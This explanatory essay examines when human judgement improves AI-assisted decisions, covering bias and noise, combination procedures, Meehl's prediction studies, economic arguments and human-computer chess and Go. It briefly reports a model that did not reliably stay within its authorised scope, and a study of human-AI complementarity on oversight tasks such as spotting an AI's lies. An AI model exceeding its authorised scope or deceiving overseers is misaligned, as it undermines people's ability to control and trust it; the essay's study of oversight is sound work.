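# Keeping Fallible Human Judgement in AI-Assisted Decisions: Benefits and Risks

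## Bias, noise and the ways to combine people with AI

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person and an AI system work on the same question before anyone acts on the answer. The practice has spread through medicine, education and public administration. People and AI systems both make mistakes, though often different ones. Whether keeping human judgement makes decisions better or worse therefore depends on what kinds of error each makes and how the procedure combines their answers into one decision.

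Take a radiologist and an AI program that read the same chest scan. Both have to say whether it shows a tumour and, if it does, how large the tumour is. (The pair is imaginary, and so are its numbers.)

### Two kinds of error

Size is the easier question to start with. Suppose the tumour's true volume is 100 cubic millimetres. The radiologist measures it on Monday and gets 108, then measures the same scan again on Friday, with no memory of the first reading, and gets 112. Both readings are too high, by 10 on average. That is the radiologist's bias: the part of a judge's error that points the same way on average. The readings also differ from each other, although the scan has not changed. Each lies 2 away from their mean of 110, and this is noise, the unwanted scatter between judgements that should agree. (The 2 is a standard deviation.) The two parts add up, once squared, to the usual measure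 of total error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The errors here are 8 and 12, their squares are 64 and 144, and the average of the squares is 104, which is 10² + 2². For any set of errors, the average square is the bias squared plus the average squared deviation from the bias. Each error is the bias plus a deviation, so its square is the bias squared, plus the deviation squared, plus twice the bias times the deviation. Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the last term drops out of the mean.

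Mean squared error adds the square of the bias to the square of the noise, so the larger of the two dominates. Halving the radiologist's bias would reduce the error from 104 to 29, while removing all of the noise would only reduce it to 100. Averaging the two readings gives 110, which removes the scatter between them but leaves the bias, while subtracting 10 from every reading removes only the bias. A hospital can detect noise by having someone read the same scan twice, but to measure bias it has to find out the tumour's actual size.

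A conventional image program returns the same number whenever it receives the same file. If that number is 105, the program has a bias of 5, no noise, and a mean squared error of 25, which is much lower than the radiologist's on this scan. Other AI systems, such as chatbots that sample their answers, can give different answers to the same input, as people do.

The yes-or-no question has no distance to measure, so one counts right and wrong answers. The opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, since that is where a person can add something. The risk is the share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also record whether the final decision was right, which gives eight possible patterns. In one of them, the radiologist would have read the scan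 correctly alone, but the program is wrong and so is the final report. People show automation bias when they accept a machine's wrong advice where their own judgement would have been right. Clinging to a wrong reading when the program is correct does just as much harm per case.

### Five arrangements

A human-AI combination is any procedure in which both a person's judgement and an AI's output can affect the final decision. A radiologist who signs whatever the program prints, without looking, is therefore not part of one, whatever the job description says. For the scan, a hospital could choose among five:

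1. The AI advises and a person decides. The program marks a suspicious patch, and the radiologist looks at both the image and the mark and then writes the report.
2. The AI decides and a person reviews. The program's report goes out unless a radiologist stops it, and the radiologist may look only at a sample.
3. A rule sends each case to one of them, which is known as deferral. The program might keep the scans on which its confidence score is high and pass the rest to the radiologist.
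4. Separate judgements are pooled. The radiologist reads the scan without seeing the program's output, and a rule fixed beforehand merges the two answers.
5. Person and AI compete on the same task. Each produces a full report, and the hospital uses the better one, or gives more of next year's scans to whichever has the better record.

These methods rest on different assumptions about where the good judgement lies. Under deferral, as Campagner and colleagues point out, only one of the two, radiologist or program, produces the final answer. That saves a reading per scan, but the rule has to pick the better judge for each case before anyone has compared their answers on it. Pooling requires two readings, but neither reader has influenced the other. Campagner and colleagues take this as their baseline and call it conditional independence, meaning that, given what is really on the scan, one reader's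 answer gives no information about the other's. They concede that many real deployments violate it. Showing the program's advice to the radiologist does so. If the radiologist agrees with the program's mark after seeing it, the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate readings, and counting it as independent confirmation is correlation neglect.

Even a very simple rule for combining two judgements requires a choice between missing more tumours and raising more false alarms. Suppose the radiologist and the program each catch 80 of every 100 tumours and correctly clear 80 of every 100 healthy scans, and their errors are independent. If the hospital reports a tumour only when both see one, it will catch 64 tumours and clear 96 healthy scans. If it reports a tumour when either sees one, it will catch 96 and clear 64. Which rule makes fewer mistakes depends on how common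 tumours are among the patients, but the hospital's choice should also depend on how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm.

The arrangements also differ in what answers they can produce. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, distinguish procedures that must select one of the two original answers from those that can produce a new one. Deferral can only select, while pooling can average a radiologist's 110 and a program's 105 into 107.5. A doctor who discusses several possible diseases with a program may also settle on one that neither proposed at first. A yes-or-no question has no third answer, and if both answer yes, a sensible procedure should give yes as well, so what matters is how it resolves disagreements.

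### Better than the person, or better than either

There are two common ways to say that a combination "works", and people often slide from one to the other. Augmentation means that the combination does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone; many papers call this complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues write it as a condition on losses, where a loss is any measure of error such as the mean squared error above:

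loss of the combination < the smaller of (loss of the person, loss of the AI)

One system can pass the weaker test and fail the stronger. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. Measured against the person, that is a gain of 14 percentage points. Measured against the AI it is a loss of 4. Per thousand reviews, giving people the AI prevented 140 errors, and keeping people in the procedure caused 40. A seller could truthfully advertise the first number to a buyer who would have got more accurate results by letting the AI run alone. In another experiment, on classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, which passes both tests. (Over the 106 experiments in the review that supplied both examples,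 combinations on average beat people alone but not the better of the two.)

Which test matters depends on what the hospital would do without the combination. If the law doesn't let the program report by itself, the alternative is the radiologist alone, so the hospital only needs to test for augmentation. If the program could run unattended, a combination without synergy is less accurate than the better of the two alone, and anyone who wants to keep the radiologist needs a reason other than accuracy, such as accountability for mistakes.

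A human-AI team can achieve synergy and still perform poorly, because synergy is a relative measure, as Ferrario and colleagues stress. If a person is right 52% of the time, an AI 54%, and the two together 57%, they have achieved synergy but are still wrong in 43 cases out of 100. The definition also ignores the size of the gain and the effort it takes. An improvement of half a percentage point that doubles a radiologist's reading time counts as synergy, just as a large improvement that takes little extra effort does.

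### Meehl's comparison

The dispute over whether to keep a person in the decision is much older than today's AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasting outcomes for individual people, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or how a student will do at college. Clinical prediction is whatever an expert does mentally with the facts of a case, while statistical prediction applies a fixed rule based on past rates to those facts. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl limited the comparison to cases where there were few possible outcomes and the expert and the rule used the same data. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

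Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports Meehl's finding that statistical predictions were about equal or superior to clinical predictions in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for including a study are. Meehl thought the studies had defects and called for more studies.

Pollock excerpts a study by Melton that was in effect an early trial of people making decisions with advice from a machine. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college entrants after interviewing them for 45 minutes to an hour. Melton compared their forecasts with those of an equation that used only a test score and high-school rank. Eleven counsellors did worse than the equation, and three did better, but not by a statistically significant margin. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they still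 tended to be less accurate than the equation, though this result was only borderline significant. The poor predictors did catch up with the good ones once they were allowed to use the statistical table. This pattern, in which the aid improves people's forecasts but the combination does not beat the aid alone, is now called augmentation without synergy.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which covered 136 studies from medicine, psychology, education, criminal justice and elsewhere. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, had already reported that 64 of the studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 showed rough equality, and 8 favoured the clinician. A study counted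 as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more information than the clinicians, so any bias in the comparison favoured the clinicians. Another review cited by Recht, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, found that 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistics, 38% were about even, and 10% favoured the clinician.

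Recht argues that the scoring method nearly settles the result in advance. Take 100 scans that look identical in the recorded data, 30 of them with tumours. If answers are scored on average accuracy, the best single answer for the whole group is "no tumour", which is right 70 times. A reader who calls 30 of them tumours, with no further information to tell which 30, can expect to be right 9 times among those and 49 times among the other 70, or 58 in all. The reader reports the correct overall rate of tumours but gets 12 fewer scans right because the calls are scattered at random. A well-fitted rule is therefore very hard to beat on identical data, and a person's chance of doing better lies in having information the rule lacks.

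### The broken leg

Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula or model does not use, has become the classic reason for keeping a person. In Grove and Meehl's version, an equation puts the probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night at 0.84. The researcher then learns that the professor has broken a thigh bone and is immobilised in a hip cast, and nobody would stick with the equation after that. The radiologist has a broken-leg case when the program flags a patch as a probable tumour and the radiologist knows that a surgeon operated on exactly that spot last month.

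Campagner and colleagues turn the idea into a formal condition that the person must be right and the algorithm wrong in some cases with the disease and some without it. This condition is looser than Meehl's example. Each broken-leg case that the person gets right and the algorithm gets wrong adds to the opportunity to correct the algorithm, but so does a lucky guess.

Grove and Meehl did not accept the example as a defence of clinical judgement. Where clinician and formula agree, they score the same, and where they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If clinicians were right in most of the disagreements, they would come out ahead overall. The studies show that they do not, so their departures from the formula must tend to be wrong. In the 64 studies that ended roughly level, the disagreements must have split about evenly, which is still no reason to pay for a second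 opinion. Either way, human correction is missing, because that would require the AI to be wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the person against it.

Grove and Meehl identify the weak point themselves. Disagreements sometimes arise because the clinician has noticed a special fact. More often, they suspect, the clinician has only weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, which is bias and noise again. Suppose the radiologist and the program disagree on 20 scans out of 100. In 4 of these the radiologist knows something decisive and is right 3 times. In the other 16 the disagreement comes from bias or noise, and the radiologist is right 5 times. The radiologist is therefore right on 8 of the 20 scans and the program on 12, so a hospital that compared only the totals would drop the radiologist. If it instead let the radiologist overrule the program in those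 4 cases only, it would get 14 of the 20 right, more than either alone.

In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two sources. They provisionally advised clinicians to set a high threshold for overruling the formula, and they were strict about what should meet it. The hip cast is special because anyone can verify it and everyone knows it would prevent a trip to the cinema. A parole board's sense that a particular prisoner has reformed has neither property.

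Technology also affects how often people have "broken leg" information, meaning relevant facts that the program does not use. Recht notes that the range of machine-readable information has grown enormously since 1954, and that language models can now process detailed health records. If a program reads the surgeon's notes along with the image, it can take last month's operation into account, so the radiologist's memory of that operation no longer adds information the program lacks.

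## Arguments for AI that cooperates or competes with people

If a program can read both the scan and the surgeon's notes, the hospital needs some other reason to keep the radiologist in the decision. Economists, social scientists and a former world chess champion have offered several. Some are about accuracy, while others are about who gains and who loses when an employer replaces the person, and those could be right even if the program makes fewer mistakes on its own.

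### Half-working automation

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, start from the way machines fail. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, compare imperfect automation of an expert's job to a jump that ends halfway across a canyon, which is no progress towards the other side. Their argument has four steps:

1. A tool that automates a task has to work almost flawlessly, because its users stop supplying the skill it replaces. Nobody would put up with a lift that kept sticking between floors.
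2. AI cannot yet do experts' whole jobs to that standard, and probably will not for most of the coming decade.
3. Until then a person must stand by to catch its failures, and a tool designed to run without that person gives poor support when a failure comes.
4. A tool built for collaboration, such as a stethoscope, is useful even when it is imperfect, and using it keeps the expert in practice.

They conclude that developers should build AI to work with doctors, teachers and lawyers wherever full automation is not achievable. They do not think collaboration is better in itself, and they accept full automation in cases such as a car's gearbox.

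Their main evidence for the third step is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off as designed, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand amid at least 19 warning and caution messages. The pilots had little recent practice at manual flying, and they stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight and leaves the flying to the pilot. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the plane lands itself.

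The crash shows how automation can leave people unprepared, but one accident cannot show how often that happens or how often autopilots prevent pilots' mistakes. The landing comparison is a better test, but Autor and Manyika give no rates for it and do not say whether pilots used the two methods in similar weather.

Their medical example could support the opposite conclusion. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported an experiment in which radiologists used CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays. The tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not, on average, make the radiologists more accurate. (Autor and Manyika write that accuracy declined, but they quote the researchers as saying only that it did not rise.) The radiologists often overrode the tool when it was confident, and often gave up their own better answers when it was uncertain. Autor and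 Manyika conclude that the tool should have been able to discuss the case with its user. A hospital manager might conclude that the tool should report alone whenever it is confident. Which remedy is better depends largely on whether the radiologist knows things the tool does not. In this experiment the radiologists did have that advantage, because CheXpert could not process patients' histories.

The second step includes a forecast, and evidence from the first year counts against it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system fails half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same month as the essay. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's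 Claude Mythos Preview. A correction between the two lowered some recent figures by up to a fifth, which is small compared with that increase.

Still, success half the time is far from flawless, and METR's tasks come mostly from software work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. As of autumn 2026, Autor and Manyika are right that AI cannot do experts' whole jobs unaided. But their timeframe of "most of the next decade" looks too confident, especially for computer work whose results are easy to check.

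The canyon metaphor also fits some kinds of work poorly. In driving, one of their own examples, AI assists human drivers and already runs taxis by itself in some cities. Partial and full automation have existed side by side, and engineers could extend full automation one city at a time.

### Intelligence as a social product

Other critics object to the goal of autonomous AI however well it works. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, argue that intelligence is social because people solve problems by cooperating, so beating one person working alone is the wrong test for a machine. If a system counts as more intelligent the less human help it gets, developers have a reason to invest in the machine and involve as few people as possible, which leaves a small group of engineers in control. The paper's example is GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Microsoft invested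 $1 billion in its development in a single year, and OpenAI had about 150 employees. They estimate that this ratio of investment to staff was roughly the same as at the Soviet state planning agency in 1975. They would prefer funders to support technology that helps large numbers of people work together, and they name Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as successes.

Game-playing programs are a difficult case for the social view. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who was convinced that one such program became so strong at chess because it had not learned from humans. A defender of the social view can fairly reply that a board game has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while hospitals and courts often have neither. But this reply limits the view to questions where people have to settle what counts as a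 good answer.

The sociologist James Evans, a co-author of *How AI Fails Us*, has since developed the idea in a *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). Evans and colleagues claim that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, such as larger primate groups, language and writing. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the accounting system still worked. Language models learn from the written record of these social exchanges. The essay also draws on experiments with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In those steps, the models produced debates between different points of view, and the experimenters found that these debates helped to explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Evans and colleagues expect the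 next leap to come from mixed groups of people and AI agents, and they want such groups to have checks and balances. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

None of this shows that a person has to be in the group. If one model can produce a useful debate by itself, the value of disagreement is not a reason to include a human. In the hiring example, one AI checks another. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but they also expect most of the minds involved to be non-biological. To show that people improve the group's decisions, they would need evidence that people contribute something the agents lack.

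Petter Holme, who studies networks, replied in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can also make their members stupid, and he cites the diminishing returns to academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with size. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity might roughly cancel out at present, in which case sociable AI agents would not get much further than people have. He also distrusts the analogy with human society, because companies may soon optimise AI into something that no longer resembles human society. Finally, he worries about the vested interests of people who promise breakthroughs, and the essay's three authors all belong to a research team at Google.

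Holme says openly that nobody knows which story is true, and he has no measurements to offer either. His reply does show what is missing from the essay, which is an account of when a group does better than its best member. (A bolder idea, mandevillian intelligence, is that individual shortcomings can themselves help a group to succeed.)

### Bargaining power

In "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson worries about what happens to people whose judgement AI can imitate. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that an AI that reproduces what workers already do is a substitute for them, while an AI that lets them do something new is a complement. Workers lose bargaining power when their employers can replace them with AI. Their expertise used to protect them because it stayed in their heads, where no company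 could own it. Once that expertise has been turned into software, a company can own, transfer and concentrate it. Economic power tends to bring political power, and the trap is that people with neither have no means of improving their position.

Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, managers and governments all push too hard towards AI that imitates people. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to cut labour costs than to open new markets. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, which favours the firm with fewer employees. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less value. If an inventor had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but nothing like modern medicine.

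Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, object that one worker's substitute is often another's complement. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the maps also let other people do the job. There were about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in the United States in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber alone. (This is a head count, so it does not show how many hours they worked or how well Uber paid them.)

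They build a model in which a job has two tasks, and neither is any use without the other:

output = the smaller of (output of task 1, output of task 2)

Only specialists are good at task 1 (navigation, in the taxi example), while anyone can do task 2 (driving). An example with invented numbers that fit the model's conditions has one specialist and two ordinary workers. Before AI, the specialist does both tasks and produces 1 unit a day, while the other two earn 0.7 each elsewhere. Once an AI takes over navigation, each of the three can produce 1.6 units by driving all day and pays 0.72 for the AI, which leaves 0.88. If competition for workers lets them keep all of that, the two ordinary workers each gain 0.18, and the specialist, who could have earned up to 1 before, loses as much as 0.12. If every worker had been a specialist, nobody would gain and adopting this AI would lower wages, which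 is the situation Brynjolfsson fears.

So whether automation is a trap depends on how many other people it allows to take part. The model does not remove the danger to specialists such as radiologists and judges. It also assumes a price for the AI without accounting for who owns it, and a company with no competitors could charge more than that.

Brynjolfsson's argument is a reason to care about which judgements companies automate, even when automation makes those judgements more accurate. He does not claim that people make better decisions than the AI that replaces them.

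### Human and machine rivals

People and AI can compete without one replacing the other. In *Harvard Business Review*, Jarrahi, Monahan and Leonardi compare them to a track team whose members race each other in one event and run a relay together in the next. Competition could improve decisions because human competitors can expose the AI's errors and learn from a strong AI.

A rival has a reason to search for weaknesses in a machine that someone who only approves its output may never look for. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, former world chess champion Garry Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985. He won every game, but in one he was drifting into trouble until he tricked the machine with a sacrifice it should have refused. Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions, still have weaknesses. They assume perfect play from both sides and don't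 account for how hard a position is for a person. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes young grandmasters who exploit this against human opponents.

For this kind of competition to work outside chess, the person has to reach an answer without seeing the AI's, and somebody has to find out later who was right. Otherwise a disagreement shows only that one of them is wrong. The human competitor also costs money, and a different AI could do the same job. The greatest difficulty is that as the AI improves, a growing share of the disagreements will result from the person's mistakes. Kasparov lost his match against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and in 2010 he wrote that a $50 program for a home computer would crush most grandmasters.

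The evidence that an AI rival can teach people is better, and it comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other programs stronger than any human followed by 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5,857,513 moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, one of the superhuman programs, to grade each move:

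quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's choice gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97. Shin and colleagues also labelled as novel the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their data.

The quality of Go players' moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. In a regression that compared each player with themselves and controlled for the stage of the game, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11. Novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones before the superhuman programs, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

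Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, so they looked separately at the other 60% and found a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line improved as well. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games that the AI played against itself, dated as if played just before the superhuman programs arrived, so that a copied AI move would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

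This makes pure memorisation unlikely, but the study compares periods and has no group of professionals who went without the programs. Shin and colleagues do not establish whether the new moves caused the better play or only accompanied it. The program that grades play is also one of the new ones, so a player who had absorbed their style might score well partly for that reason. I don't give that much weight, since these programs beat every human and the moves they prefer are probably stronger.

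*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier paper on Go after AlphaGo, suggests that people improve when they can observe an AI's reasoning processes. Merely playing against strong programs may help less. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence*, claims that playing a computer brings no lasting improvement and that no one has reached a competitive level without a club or a coach. Kasparov is more optimistic. He reports that countries with few coaches can now produce prodigies, and that young players broke Bobby Fischer's 1958 record for the youngest grandmaster twenty times between 1991 and 2010, though he credits databases of past games as well as engines. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman warns in a column for the chess news site ChessBase that even if an engine is right that a position is good, this is little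 help to a player who then faces a move he has not analysed.

### Human-computer chess teams

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried playing with a computer instead of against one. *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It* (De Cremer and Kasparov, 2021) describes a 1998 match of "advanced chess" in León, Spain, in which Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a PC. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The PC handled the calculation and left Kasparov free to think about strategy, but it gave Topalov the same help and cancelled an advantage Kasparov usually had. Melton's weaker counsellors had caught up with the better ones in much the same way once they could use the statistical table. The two chess matches totalled only ten games, too few to show how much of the change in results was luck.

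The most famous result came in 2005, in an online "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, went out early, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) names the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398. Some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. In the final, the pair won 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own.

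The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran different engines on three ordinary computers. For each move they picked about three candidates, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They each analysed different lines, then compared the engines' evaluations of the best ones. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. They also knew about the horizon effect, in which an engine misses something important because it lies just beyond its search depth. In the one decisive game of the final, they had prepared a sharp line that Stephen had found in a correspondence game. On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first in favour of one that would force Dobrov to misplace his queen.

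De Cremer and Kasparov conclude that a good process can matter more than strong players or powerful machines. The amateurs' account fits that conclusion, and their win is a real case of synergy, since they finished ahead of even the Hydra machines. But it was one tournament, and a single win decided the final. Cramton and Stephen also had unusual opening preparation, so it is hard to tell how much their handling of the engines contributed.

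Cramton also qualified for the final of the eighth freestyle event, and by then, according to ChessBase, several of the other finalists had links to a single engine, Rybka. The human role shrank further as engines improved. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), writes that the person's main job had been to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed. He says engines have for years been too strong for a person to do this usefully. Choosing between engines has become worthwhile again because new ones work on quite different principles, he writes, but a program now makes the choice. Cowen's post is brief and doesn't record match results, but it is consistent with the rest of this history.

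### If AI becomes the better judge

In 2005, Hydra was already a far better chess player than Cramton or Stephen, yet their team finished ahead of it. So a person can still be useful when an AI is the better judge on average. The person stops helping once people can no longer tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, and in chess that seems to have happened some years after machines overtook people.

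Autor and Manyika's argument would stop applying one task at a time, because they would automate any task at which AI no longer needs a person as a fail-safe. Until then, the argument can apply even to an AI much better than any expert, since someone with little practice still has to handle its rare failures. The idea that intelligence is social would still be a reason to consult several judges who differ from each other, but those judges could all be machines, as when a program picks between chess engines. People would belong in the group only where they had information or aims that the AI lacked.

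The Turing Trap would become more serious, since people whom AI outperforms have less to bargain with. Keeping a reviewer whose corrections make decisions worse would not help, because an employer can dismiss that reviewer at any time. Brynjolfsson's remedies are mostly about tax and training, and those would still be available. (Accountability for mistakes is a further reason to involve people, and it does not depend on who is more accurate.)

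As the AI improved, human rivals would expose fewer of its errors, but people could still learn from it. KataGo could find room for improvement in professional play because it plays better than the professionals. This is a good reason for people to keep practising their judgement alongside a superior AI and compare the answers, but not to follow the human answer when the two disagree.

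## How two fallible judges can beat the better one

A program and a less accurate person can together do better than the program alone, because the two may fail on different cases. How much they can gain depends on how often exactly one of them is right and how often the procedure for choosing between their answers then picks that one, both of which can be counted.

### Opportunity and risk

The imaginary radiologist and program disagreed on 20 scans out of 100, and the radiologist was right on 8 of those. Suppose they were both right on 70 of the other 80 scans and both wrong on 10.

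| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Radiologist wrong | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The opportunity is 8% and the risk is 12%. Now imagine a perfect chooser, someone who sees both answers and always picks a right one if there is one. This chooser fails only on the 10 scans where both are wrong, and so gets 90 right. That is 8 more than the program, because the chooser keeps all of the program's right answers and adds the opportunity. It is also 12 more than the radiologist, for the matching reason:

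perfect chooser's accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity = person's accuracy + risk

The more accurate judge is the one with less to gain, so the perfect chooser beats the better judge by the smaller of the two numbers:

gain over the better judge = min(opportunity, risk)

If the radiologist were right and the program wrong on only 1 scan in 100, choosing between their answers could improve on the program's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

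This gain depends on how often the two judges are wrong on the same scans, as well as on their accuracies. With accuracies of 78% and 82%, independent errors would make both judges wrong on about 4 scans (22% of 18%), leaving an opportunity of 14 and a risk of 18. In the table they are both wrong on 10, which reduces the opportunity and the risk by 6 each. With the same accuracies, the possible gain could range from 0 points, if the radiologist was wrong on every scan that the program got wrong, to 18 points, if they were never wrong on the same scan.

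Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define opportunity and risk in this way and measured both on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight sets related to the oversight of AI, such as spotting an AI's lies or judging whether a plan of action is safe. Groups of three people, working without AI, voted on each answer and were right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so a perfect chooser would have scored 78.0%. (Independent errors would have given an opportunity of nearly 22%.)

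They also compared people with a second AI. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, while those of people and a model had a correlation of 0.41. On the questions set aside for testing, always picking the better of the two models' answers would have scored 74.9%, and doing the same with people and either model would have scored at least 78.1%. This is some evidence that a second AI would be less useful than a person as the other judge. But Shi and colleagues picked questions on which a model did badly and rejected many sets on which models did too well, so the possible gain in ordinary work could be much smaller.

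Real selection rules capture very little of this opportunity. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, judges and confidence measure. Even when they chose the selection rule that scored best on the test itself, it did 0.3 points worse on average than the better judge. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found an opportunity of 8.9% when they paired people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but their selection rule gained only 0.4 points. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to use its answer.

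### Who wins the disagreements

A perfect chooser sets the upper limit on accuracy, but measuring how a real procedure performs also requires recording its final decision. Campagner and colleagues write each case as three digits, for the person, the AI and the final decision in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a case marked 101, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the final decision was right.

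Take the rule under which the radiologist may overrule the program only in the 4 scans where the radiologist knows something decisive. The 100 scans then divide as follows:

| Pattern | What happened | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the decision | 70 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the decision | 10 |
| 101 | The radiologist prevailed and was right | 3 |
| 010 | The radiologist prevailed and was wrong | 1 |
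| 011 | The program prevailed and was right | 11 |
| 100 | The program prevailed and was wrong | 5 |

The two remaining patterns, 110 and 001, never occur, because under this rule the final decision always agrees with at least one judge. The rule gets 84 scans right, more than the radiologist's 78 and the program's 82.

Campagner and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every procedure that leaves an agreed answer alone. Such a procedure achieves synergy exactly when both of these hold:

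Pr(101) > Pr(010)

Pr(011) > Pr(100)

The first condition, human correction, requires that when the person and the AI disagree and the decision follows the person, the AI is wrong more often than right. The second, algorithmic correction, requires the same of the person when the decision follows the AI.

The proof takes two subtractions. The final decision is right in patterns 101, 011 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011 and 111. Patterns 011 and 111 cancel, so the final decision's lead over the AI is Pr(101) − Pr(010). Likewise, its lead over the person is Pr(011) − Pr(100). For the radiologist and the program, these leads are 3 − 1 = 2 scans and 11 − 5 = 6 scans.

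Human correction is less demanding than it sounds, because it requires only that the person be right in most of the disagreements where they prevail. The radiologist was right in only 8 of the 20 disagreements, and the rule adopted the radiologist's answer in only 3 of those 8. It was enough that the radiologist prevailed rarely and was usually right when they did. If the AI is the more accurate judge, human correction is also the only condition to check. The more accurate judge must be right in most of the disagreements overall, so if the AI was wrong in most of those where the person prevailed, it must have been right in most of the others.

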